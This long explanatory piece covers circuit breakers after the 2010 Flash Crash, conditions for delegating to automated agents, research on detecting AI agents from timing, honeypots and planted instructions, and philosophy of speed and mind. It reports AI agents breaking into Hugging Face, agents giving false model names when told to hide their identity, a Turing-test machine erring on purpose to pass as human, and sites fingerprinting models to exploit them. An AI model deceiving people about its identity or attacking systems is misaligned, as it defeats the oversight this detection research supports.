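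In the stock market, many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that a person could check what was happening. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms stayed out, which was prudent for each of them but left hardly any buyers. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Shares in the household goods maker Procter & Gamble fell 36%. Some shares traded at a penny because market makers, firms obliged to quote a price at all times, had posted offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept.

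Adding human judgement at this stage made the shortage of buyers worse, but it is hard to blame the people involved, because they had minutes to understand events that regulators took almost five months to explain.

### Why a five-second pause worked

The pause in the E-mini came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the chairman of the company that runs the exchange told Congress that in the last second before the pause, a stop order for 150 contracts took the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25, setting off another that took it to 1,056. The exchange's software detected that the orders would move the price by more than six points and stopped matching buyers with sellers. Traders could still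 enter, change and cancel orders. Five seconds later the market reopened at 1,056.75, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

Five seconds is long enough to press a button but too short for most people to work out why a market is collapsing. The pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders accumulate before anyone could sell again, and programs may well have sent most of those orders. If so, the circuit breaker worked without much human judgement in the moment, since people had chosen the six-point threshold and the five-second pause beforehand.

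Duffy says the pause helped the recovery, and points out that the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. He had an interest in saying so, and one crash can't show what would have happened without the pause. The timing is still fairly good evidence that it helped, because prices had fallen almost continuously for more than four minutes and stopped falling at the pause.

The exchanges also had market-wide circuit breakers, but these never tripped because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have halted trading. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, but a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price would have stood.

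### Circuit breakers since 2010

In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that all American exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. That October, Berman reported that the rule had halted about a dozen shares and that the trial was a success. However, he was judging his own agency's rule, and nothing like the Flash Crash had happened since.

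The exchanges later replaced these halts with price bands. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that the bands follow a share's average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside them, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This gives the price time to recover before trading stops. The market-wide breakers are now triggered by falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes similar limits for futures, plus a two-minute pause outside American trading hours if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

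Later results were mixed. The market-wide breakers stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time the market reopened in a reasonably orderly way. But on 24 August 2015, the price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds in one day. Traders struggled to value a fund when they couldn't trade some of the shares inside it, so halts in those shares made the fund's price less reliable.

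China's experience with trading halts was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, and the two thresholds were close together. The authorities suspended the rule that week.

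A pause therefore seems to help most when buyers exist but haven't had time to arrive. It helps less when people really want to sell, or when it stops only part of a connected system. Many errors also don't trigger circuit breakers based on price. On the morning of Knight's loss, its trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, but only 37 of those moved by more than 10%, so the other 38 could not have triggered the 10% rule. A limit on Knight's own orders would have caught the fault in all 75, which is why the two kinds of control complement each other.

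### When delegation worked

Four conditions explain much of the difference between the successes and the failures: a narrow task, a known environment, actions that people can reverse, and a tested way to stop the system.

| | Narrow task | Known environment | Reversible action | Tested halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx on a warship | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, the crew can hold fire |
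| Patriot in 2003 | Yes | No, the sky was full of friendly aircraft | No | The crew could decline to fire |
| Knight's router | Yes | Yes, but an old function remained in the software | Only at a loss | No |
| The E-mini pause | Yes | Yes | Yes, it ends after five seconds | Yes |

The E-mini pause had all four. Phalanx shows that an irreversible action can still be acceptable when the alternative is probably losing the ship. Patriot's task was as narrow as Phalanx's, but almost everything in the sky around it was friendly, and its rules had not allowed for this.

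The Flash Crash also shows that a halt must cover all the systems that interact. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. The stock market had many exchanges and hundreds of firms, each with its own rule for when to stop. White worries about a "flash war" in which two nuclear powers' automatic systems react to each other before any leader notices. This is speculation, but in such a war there would be no exchange to pause both sides, and nobody could cancel the results afterwards.

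A general-purpose agent, by design, does not meet the first two conditions. Its makers want it to do whatever a user asks, wherever its tools reach, so nobody can write a rule for it as simple as the one Phalanx follows. Some of its actions, such as sending a message or paying a stranger, are hard to undo. Designers can add a halt, but it is harder to test than a halt on an exchange. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used several companies' systems, and no single company could have stopped everything they were doing.

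A company can restore some of the missing conditions by narrowing the agent's job. The network defender that may only block outside addresses, for ten minutes at a time, has a simple task, and blocking an address that briefly usually does little lasting harm. It resembles the E-mini pause more than a Patriot battery. But each such restriction also removes some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose agent useful.

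## Telling from its timing that a machine is acting

People have to realise they are dealing with an AI agent before they can halt it or complain to its owner. The victim of an attack often sees only the requests that reach a server and when they arrive. When agents broke into Hugging Face, the company didn't know at first whose they were, and a person could have matched their average pace for a while.

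An observer in this position may want to know:

- whether the actor is a person or a machine;
- if it is a machine, whether it is a simple script that follows fixed steps or an AI agent that uses a language model to choose them;
- if it is an AI agent, which model and which software are behind it.

Timing helps much more with some of these than with others, and none of the answers would settle whether the actor has a mind.

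### A server built to attract attackers

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt from late 2024. For about three months, Reworr and Volkov ran a network of honeypots at ten internet addresses in various countries. Honeypots are deliberately vulnerable computers that let their owners watch attackers. Beforehand, they tested their own hacking agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

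A correct reply to the honeypot's message within 1.7 seconds almost certainly comes from a machine. The message, about 180 characters long, told any language model reading it to enter a made-up command, "cat8193". At Zheng and Meister's reading rates, a person takes 4 to 6 seconds to read the message. Typing the seven characters at 51 words a minute takes another 1.6 seconds.

However, most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also replied within 1.7 seconds. The value of a quick reply as evidence depends on how much more often one kind of actor gives it than another:

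odds after = odds before × P(quick reply | agent) / P(quick reply | alternative)

A quick reply is strong evidence that a machine is acting, but it barely helps to distinguish an agent from a script. Suppose that 90% of agents, 80% of scripts and 1% of people reply within 1.7 seconds (invented figures). A reply that fast multiplies the odds that the sender is an agent rather than a person by 90, but the odds that it is an agent rather than a script by only about 1.1.

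The planted instruction helped tell AI agents from scripts, because a script can't follow an English sentence that its author didn't foresee. A person could follow it, but not as fast as an AI agent. Among 8,130,731 attempts to interact with the honeypots, Reworr and Volkov found eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. If they had relied on speed alone, they would have suspected millions of scripts of being AI agents.

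Even some of the eight were doubtful. One attacker followed the instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both tests. Another followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought the second attacker was probably a person who happened to comply, but said it might be a slow agent.

### Agents that are slower than people

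A ten-second delay is even harder to interpret now that many agents use models that reason before they act, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which averages 19 seconds per response. If only 10% of agents reply within 1.7 seconds, a reply that fast still points to a machine but is rare. A slower reply barely changes the odds, because 90% of agents and 99% of people take longer than 1.7 seconds.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compares the three kinds of visitor on a test shopping website, where each had to find products such as a USB drive.

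| | Scripts | People | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median gap between requests | 0.40 seconds | 0.59 seconds | 3.22 seconds |
| Median time over which a visit's requests arrived | 4.4 seconds | 39.4 seconds | 43.6 seconds |

The agents left gaps between requests more than five times as long as people did, although their visits took about as long overall. A browser may send several requests for one click, so the 0.59-second gap isn't a reaction time. A rule that treats the fastest visitors as AI agents would have flagged the scripts first, then the people.

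Four classifiers that used 40 features of each visit did much better than any such rule. All four recognised all 24 human visits in the test. Their only mistakes were in telling scripts and agents apart. One labelled 46 of the 360 script visits as agents, and another labelled 47.

A slow agent may still write faster than any person can type. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a log from an attack on a honeypot by Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model. The honeypot rejected a paragraph the agent had submitted, and 8.9 seconds later the agent sent a new one of 62 words. An expert typist would need 31 seconds just to type it. The delay alone looks human, but a person could have sent that much text in that time only by pasting something already written.

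The planted instruction also works less well on newer models. Pasquini and colleagues tried a similar one on five models from 2026, asking each agent to report its model's name to an address on the server. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own name, and all of them described the message as an attempt to manipulate them. Many also called the machine a trap. But the agents still sent something to the address 27 times, such as an empty message or a made-up name. An ordinary script would be unlikely to do that, so the instruction might still separate scripts from agents, though it would also warn the attacker.

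### Seven browsing agents and 56 students

Besides the time between requests, a website can record each key press, scroll and mouse movement to the millisecond. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that did this and sent seven AI browsing agents to it, a thousand times each. These were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and two open-source programs, Browser Use and Skyvern. The agents booked a flight, shopped, and posted in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

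The agents' typing differed clearly from the students'. Browser Use held each key for about 10 milliseconds and waited 5 before the next, for a total of about 15 milliseconds per character. An expert typist at 120 words a minute takes about 100. Manus took 54, only about twice as fast as the expert. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text instead, and Claude normally filled in a field without typing. The students' timing varied much more than any agent's, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last.

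Scrolling distinguished the agents from the students less clearly. The agents' pages moved in jumps, while the students generally scrolled for longer and less regularly. But ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students.

Mouse movements were some of the strongest evidence. When an agent clicked, its pointer appeared at the target without crossing the screen, whereas a student's pointer left a continuous trail. Even a person with extraordinary reactions would have to move the mouse, so this difference isn't really about speed.

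Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to name the visitor as one of the seven agents or a human. They report its performance as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of visits given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of visits deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier averaged 0.9994 across the eight labels using behaviour alone, where 1 is a perfect score. It averaged 0.82 when it used only the technical details a browser reveals, such as screen size and fonts, largely because several agents ran on the same computers and so had identical details.

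The near-perfect score applies only to tasks the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but part of that gain may come from recognising the particular machines in the study.

The classifier also needs time to collect data. With behaviour alone, its score levelled off after about three minutes, and the agents typically finished a task within that time. With browser details added, the score levelled off after about one minute. A shop could therefore identify an agent before it paid, but an attack that takes only a few seconds would be over before the classifier identified it.

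Wang and colleagues then switched on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself, while the other six agents completed their tasks. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven. This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on the free controls, but the comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers had trained it on those seven agents and didn't test Cloudflare's paid service.

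### Pauses and bursts

A browsing agent usually works in a cycle. Software shows the model the current page, the model works out what to do, and the software carries out the resulting actions in quick succession. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that this cycle produces bursts of actions less than a second apart, separated by longer pauses while the model is thinking.

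Average speed can hide this pattern. In an invented example, an agent leaves gaps of 6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds before four actions, and a person leaves gaps of 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9. Both average about 1.6 seconds. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely the gaps spread around that average, is 2.6 seconds for the agent and 0.3 for the person. A detector that measures the spread could easily tell them apart.

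Choudhary and colleagues tested the idea on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a program for automating browsers. They compared these with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep bots out) and artificial data representing scripts. They designed four features to capture pauses and bursts, then removed features one at a time to see which the detector needed.

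The detector needed none of the four. It still caught every agent when the only features left were how often the mouse reported a movement and how much the length of clicks varied. Playwright, the program that operated the browser, reports few mouse movements, and its clicks all last almost the same time. The detector was recognising Playwright, so it would presumably catch an agent whether its model took a second or a minute to respond.

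This shows that the detector could work without the pauses and bursts, not that they are absent. It also weakens the claim that the detector can tell agents from scripts. The study's scripts were artificial, so its results don't rule out that a real script running through Playwright could produce the same mouse movements and clicks as an agent.

Older detectors that classify a website's visitors only as people or scripts can mistake agents for people. In the same study, Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors of this kind and tested them on agents. One labelled 39.1% of the agents as people, two others labelled about a third as people, and the fourth labelled none as people. After the researchers added "agent" as a third label and trained on examples of it, their detectors identified every agent.

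### Which model is acting

Timing matters more when the agents all use the same software. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) had 14 language models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. The harness left the same traces for every model, so mostly timing was left to tell them apart. The best clues were how much the gaps between actions varied, how long the model waited before a click, and how long it took to act at all.

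F1 scores ranged from 96% for the easiest model to recognise, on one set of tasks, to 45% for the hardest, on another. Random guessing among the 14 models would score about 7%. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. A website therefore has to record many events before it can identify the model with any confidence.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, but scored between 0.74 and 0.81 when trained on both. The timing therefore depends on the combination of model and harness, and possibly on the computers as well. They ran some models on their own machine and reached others over the internet, but didn't test whether different chips or locations would change the timing. This is a serious gap, because in the Doom experiments of Shin and colleagues,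 most of the harmful delay came from the computer that ran the model.

Someone investigating an attack has less evidence, because the attacker's commands reach the server without a web page to record them. Pasquini and colleagues address this with honeypots that make the agent supply evidence to obtain what it is seeking. They call these shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word revealed where a speaker came from. In one trap, a fake server offers passwords and keys for electrical substations. To open a session, the agent must state which model it runs on. It must then write several documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before the server releases anything.

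Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on a range of attacks. Agents often give the names of retired models, so the investigator takes the first plausible name that isn't on a list of common false ones. If no name qualifies, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from each model. Together, these methods identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs.

Timing contributed nothing to that figure, which came mostly from the agents' own statements. Those statements alone were enough to identify the model correctly in 84 to 90% of runs, depending on the trap. Writing style alone was enough in 36 to 54% of runs, which is far better than the 7% expected from guessing among 15 models but too unreliable to support an accusation.

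The two kinds of evidence held up very differently when Pasquini and colleagues told six models to hide their identity and give a false name. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the share of runs in which their statements identified the right model fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the right model in 77%, compared with 81% when the agents had no such instruction. (These figures are higher than in the main test, perhaps because the classifier already had samples from every model, harness and task involved.)

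Suppose an investigator accepts a stated name only if it belongs to a model with known writing samples, and otherwise relies on style. The investigator would have been right in 79% of the runs with false names. This was an easy test of the rule, though, because none of the false names belonged to the 15 models with known samples.

Timing is much better at revealing the harness. Another trap leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records what happens. Some harnesses abandon the request after a fixed time, some let the model do other work while it waits, and others just wait. The trap also records whether several requests arrive together or one after another, and whether the harness hides parts of a password before the model sees it. These clues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. They work because the limits are set in the harness software and stay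 much the same whichever model is using it.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also describes a system that combines the timing of requests with other evidence, including details of the encrypted connection, the information a browser sends with each request, and behaviour on the page. Two of its test pages have the same input field and button, but the button works on only one. Another test covers how agents handle parts of a page that respond when the pointer rests on them. An agent's behaviour in such tests may identify it even if its speed is unremarkable.

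Attackers can also use these methods. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could identify a visiting model and then show it a page designed to exploit that model's known weaknesses.

### From the laboratory to a real website

High scores in these studies can hide many false alarms. One classifier that Choudhary and colleagues tried, which used a single feature, caught every agent only because it labelled every visitor an agent. False alarms can also be a problem for a good detector where agents are rare, as they were for Patriot when enemy missiles were rare. If 1% of visits come from agents, and the detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, half of the visits it flags are from people. In *FP-Agent*, agents made 7,000 visits and people made only 546, so its precision may be much lower on a website that mostly serves people.

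The human samples are also too small to show that false alarms are as rare as 1%. A detector that wrongly flagged 12% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all 24 human visits in *Proof-of-Agentness* correctly. The 56 students are a larger group, but they probably use computers in similar ways to one another. Someone who dictates text, or who navigates with the keyboard because using a mouse is painful, might look more like an agent than any of the students did.

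Most of the results also concern agents that the detector was trained on. FP-Agent can only choose among its seven agents and a human, so it can't flag a visitor as something new. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could do this by leaving one model out of the training data and checking whether the classifier ranked its visits as less familiar than those of the other models. For most models it did so somewhat better than chance. But it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks for Seed 2.0 Lite, the model it identified best when trained on all 14. A detector can therefore easily mistake a model it wasn't trained on for another, even if that model would be easy to identify after training.

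People who want an agent to pass as human can make it imitate human timing, so human-like timing does not prove that a person is acting.

Agents that have no reason to hide can identify themselves instead. An emerging system called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically, which is much harder to fake than a name. A website can use a valid signature to identify whose agent is visiting, whatever its speed. But the system is voluntary, so an unsigned request could come from a person, a script or an agent whose owner chose not to sign.

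## Whether speed is evidence of a mind

Someone who knows that a very fast actor is a machine may still wonder whether it has a mind. The word "mind" covers at least two things. One is flexible, goal-directed thought, meaning the ability to work out how to reach a goal, even in situations nobody prepared for. The other is conscious experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the actor.

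Behaviour can be good evidence of thought, because thinking changes what an actor manages to do. It is much weaker evidence of experience, and speed hardly bears on experience at all. A computer could run a brain emulation at a thousandth of human speed and then at a thousand times human speed, and the emulation would go through the same steps in the same order both times. Anyone who thinks it is conscious when it runs fast has little reason to change their mind when it runs slowly, and a faster run won't persuade people who think no program could be conscious. Speed could more plausibly be evidence of thought.

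### How pace affects the minds people see

People seem to judge how much mind something has partly by how fast it moves. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), reported four experiments in which people saw the most mind in things that moved at about human speed. They called this tendency timescale bias.

In the first experiment, 185 students and 55 passers-by rated a selection of 22 targets, including animals, plants, a rock and human beings. For each target, they marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast it moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. Humans averaged 68 for speed and 108 for mind, and Venus flytraps averaged 40 and 32. The further a target's speed was from the human one, in either direction, the less mind people tended to see in it. The average correlation between this distance and the mind rating was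 −0.44 to −0.63 in the three groups of participants, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Brain weight didn't predict the animals' mind ratings. But people already have beliefs about animals such as horses and houseflies, and speed may go along with other traits that make one seem cleverer than the other.

The second experiment used unfamiliar targets. Sixty-three students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures. Each student saw three films at roughly human pace, three at 7 to 45% of that pace, and three at 2.5 to 8 times that pace. They rated how conscious and intelligent each target seemed, how much it thought about its action and how intentional the action was. Targets moving at roughly human pace scored highest, and students were especially reluctant to see a mind in the fastest ones. However, the fast films lasted 3 seconds on average,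 compared with 26 seconds for those at human pace, so students had much less time to see anything that looked clever.

In the third experiment, 49 students watched films of people walking along a city street. In the first film each student saw, the walker moved at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres a second. The middle speed was about normal for a city of that size. Students rated how competent, intelligent and smart the walker seemed, and whether the walker appeared to have a mind. Walkers at normal speed got the highest ratings and, this time, the slowest walkers got the lowest.

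In the last experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob that oozed down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the people behind it moved at a third of its pace, at the same pace, or about three times as fast. Students saw more mind in the blob when its pace matched that of the people. This is the most important of the four results because it is the only one in which the target did the same thing in every condition. It is also the weakest, since by the test that Morewedge and colleagues used, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time even if the people's pace made no difference.

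### Less mind, or less liked

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, proposed that a halo effect might explain the results instead. People may simply like someone who walks at a normal speed, and then rate that person higher on any good quality. The original experiments couldn't rule this out, because intelligence and competence are both good qualities. Preston had also worked on those experiments.

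Hernandez and colleagues included bad traits that require thought, such as scheming, to separate the two explanations. If a normal pace makes people see more mind, the normal walker should seem better at scheming, but if it only makes them like the walker, the normal walker should seem to scheme less. Ninety-six students watched the films of walkers from the original research and rated each walker from 1 to 7 on 16 traits.

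| | Slow walker | Normal walker | Fast walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight good traits, average | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Eight bad traits, average | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| Smart | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

The normal walker scored lowest on the bad traits, as the halo explanation predicts. Students thought the fast walker was as smart as the normal one and more scheming, so it is hard to say they saw less of a mind in the fast walker.

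Liking is only part of the explanation. The students also rated how positively they felt about each walker. These ratings statistically accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and higher scores on bad traits, but only 22% of the link between unusual speed and lower scores on good traits. The original experiments measured good traits, so most of the effect they found is still unexplained. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers and say their explanation may not apply to robots or animals.

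The effect may also need unusual speeds. In an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) pointed out that the slow and fast walkers in the original films moved at speeds rarely seen on a street. She filmed walkers at 3.9, 4.7 and 5.7 kilometres an hour, all within the normal range, with nobody else in view. Her 64 participants could generally tell the speeds apart, but they gave the walkers almost identical mind ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7.

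A study of this size would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the original street films. It could easily have missed a smaller one, and a narrower range of speeds should produce a smaller effect. Zhuzha also removed the other pedestrians, who may have made the original fast and slow walkers look odd. Her participants did see more mind in walkers they liked, which fits the halo explanation.

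### Whether people would overlook a fast mind

These experiments give some reason to think that people could overlook a mind because it moves too fast. The best evidence comes from the films of robots, but the fastest targets in them moved at only eight times human pace. A network defender that responds in a twentieth of a second doesn't visibly move. Its operators see a list of blocked addresses, and participants in these experiments were never asked to judge whether something had a mind from a list like that.

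People also readily see minds in some fast machines. ChatGPT writes far faster than any person, yet in a survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought it might have some degree of conscious experience. Fluent conversation evidently mattered more to these respondents than speed.

Observers may instead notice a fast mind but misjudge what it is like. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found that people take a quick decision as a sign of certainty. They think worse of someone who quickly decides to do wrong than of someone who hesitates first, and better of someone who quickly decides to do right. A hospital administrator who believed a person had cut off the hospital's connections in a twentieth of a second might think that person unusually callous. If the administrator knew software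 had done it, they would probably take the same speed as a sign of an automatic rule.

People can also make the opposite mistake and see minds where there are none. In a classic experiment that Zhuzha describes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving. All but one of the viewers described the shapes as living beings, including one who told a story about a man whose date arrives with another man. The shapes moved at a human pace and seemed to respond to each other. Pace is therefore poor evidence either for or against a mind.

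### Turing's machine that waits before it answers

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). As the philosopher Ned Block describes it in an extract in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, a judge in one room exchanges typed messages with a computer in a second and a person in a third. The computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

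A computer playing the imitation game would reveal itself at once if it answered at full speed. In the sample conversation in Turing's paper, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, 105,621, comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. A computer of the time could have added the numbers correctly in a fraction of a second. Turing explained that a machine built for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

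Turing saw that this made the test unfair to machines. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Nobody would conclude from this that the man can't think. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine passes anyway.

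The reply implies that passing the test could be evidence of thought, but failing it is only weak evidence against thought. A defender that answers every message within 50 milliseconds would fail, and the judge would have learned only that it is fast. A fairer judge would hold every reply for five minutes before reading it, so that only the content could affect the verdict.

### Dennett's slow twin

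The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought speed mattered much more than that. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he argued that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He compared it to software for shooting down missiles that makes all the right decisions but runs a thousand times too slowly to hit one.

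Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. Dennett thought one could reasonably say that the fast machine has a mind and refuse to say the same of the slow one.

Speed matters only relative to the surroundings, and Dennett expressly denied that anything mysterious happens above some critical speed. If everything that mattered to the slow machine also happened a million times more slowly, it would cope as well as its fast twin. So once a defender is fast enough to keep up with attacks, making it faster doesn't make it any more of a mind. If attackers need minutes for each step, a response in a tenth of a second is as good as one in a thousandth.

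Dennett's argument was part of a dispute with another American philosopher, John Searle, who held that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. Searle accepted that a silicon device might copy everything a brain does, at the same speed, but said that a robot with such a device could still be a "total zombie", with no mental life. Dennett replied that Searle's real subject was consciousness, and that he had given no way to tell from the outside whether anything has it. They were partly using "mind" in different senses. Dennett's requirement concerns what a robot can do, while Searle's doubt would remain however fast the robot was.

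Dennett also took seriously the possibility that only living tissue could think fast enough. He said he would bet a considerable sum that anything with the quick wits of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, was controlled by an organic brain. That bet looks less safe now that a robot can beat professionals at table tennis, although C-3PO has a much wider range of abilities.

### Block's table of answers

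Reacting fast enough for a task is not sufficient evidence of a mind. A car's airbag begins to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, well before the driver could react. It handles the one event it is designed for, but nobody believes it thinks about how to respond.

A very fast response can also come from planning. In 50 milliseconds, a good chess program on an ordinary computer can examine tens of thousands of positions, comparing its possible moves with the replies to each. The program is planning, though only about chess. The airbag could have exactly the same response latency, so latency alone does not show whether a machine is planning.

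Block took the point much further in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that could pass Turing's test for an hour without thinking. Its programmers list every sensible hour-long conversation. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. Its replies are as good as those of the people who wrote the list, but Block argued that all the intelligence belongs to them. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

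A machine that only looks up stored answers might be extremely fast. We would also expect its replies to be apt, so quick, apt replies can't rule out such a machine.

The obvious difficulty is the size of the list. Suppose an attacker on a network has 100 possible moves at each step. A table of responses to every three-step attack needs

100³ = 1,000,000 entries,

which would fit on a phone. For every 50-step attack, it needs

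100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ entries,

and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions.

If Block's machine is possible in principle, then thinking can't just be a matter of behaving in the right way, even if nobody ever builds the machine. But Stuart Shieber, an American computer scientist, argued in 2014 that a machine that only stores conversations couldn't pass a reasonably long Turing test, because it wouldn't fit in the universe. By the same reasoning, an actual defender that copes with long and varied attacks must be doing something that takes less storage than looking up each one.

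That something still might not be planning. A neural network trained on millions of past attacks learns regularities and applies them to similar cases, rather than storing a response to each possible attack. It can respond well in one quick pass, without comparing options, and it is a much more realistic alternative to the planner than Block's list.

### Five ways to tell a reflex from a planner

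Suppose the defender's owners want to know whether it thinks about what it is doing. They build a copy of the hospital's network, where tests can't hurt patients. The table lists five tests they could run and what each kind of system would do.

| Test | A reflex | A planner | What a large store of learned responses could imitate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New kind of attack | Does nothing, or gives its usual response | Finds the cause of the harm and tries something that suits it | A good response, if the attack resembles a stored one |
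| Feint | Responds fully to the decoy every time | Holds something back and adapts after a mistake | Holding back, if its training included feints |
| Changed goal | Carries on as before | Changes many different actions at once | The right change, for goals its training covered |
| Plan interrupted halfway | Finishes the sequence or starts it again | Revises the remaining steps | A sensible next step from the new position |
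| Log replayed slowly | Shows a trigger and a command | Shows options compared before the choice | A plausible explanation that played no part in the choice |

Suppose someone attacks the hospital in a new way, by flooding its booking page with appointments and then cancelling them all. Every request is valid, so a rule against malformed traffic never applies. A planner could notice that the booking system is slowing down, trace the cause and limit how many appointments one account can make. If the defender has 20 possible actions and only one works, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of guessing right in at least four of five such attacks is about 3 in 100,000, so that many successes would be hard to explain by luck.

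Memory is much harder to rule out. The training data of a defender built on a large language model may describe nearly every published attack, including this one. The owners would do better to invent a small network protocol with unique rules, give the defender a description of it, and attack through a weakness in those rules. They could also make the attacks progressively less like anything in the training data. As the resemblance fades, performance should drop more for a defender that retrieves stored responses than for one that plans.

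The action envelope described earlier lets the defender block at most 100 new addresses an hour. An attacker who knows this can feint by sending harmless traffic from 100 addresses, waiting for the defender to use up its blocks, and then beginning the real attack. A defender that acts by reflex would use up its blocks every time, while one that plans would keep some in reserve once it detected that the traffic was doing no damage.

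A system could also have learned a fixed habit of keeping 20 blocks back, so the owners should sometimes make the first wave the dangerous one, where the right decision is to use all 100 blocks immediately. A planner should adjust how much it holds back to what it expects to happen next. A fixed habit would seriously harm the hospital in one of the two cases.

**A changed goal.** Psychologists have used this test on animals. In a study reported in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. Back at the lever, those rats pressed less than the others, even though no pellets came out during the test and pressing had never made them ill. They seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever produced pellets with their new dislike of them. The next year, Adams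 found that rats with much more practice kept pressing regardless, though later experiments haven't always found this effect. Watching a rat press before the pellets lost their appeal would not have shown whether it was pursuing a goal or acting out of habit.

For the defender, the owners could change which services matter most. On Monday the website comes first, and on Tuesday the ambulance line does. With ten services, there are

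10! = 3,628,800

possible orders of importance. If the defender can face 1,000 different situations, a table that covered every order would need about 3.6 billion entries. The owners can pick an order at random, state it in a sentence and see whether the defender's choices change to match. Of the five tests, this one is probably the hardest to pass from memory, because the number of combinations grows so fast and the owners needn't think of anything clever.

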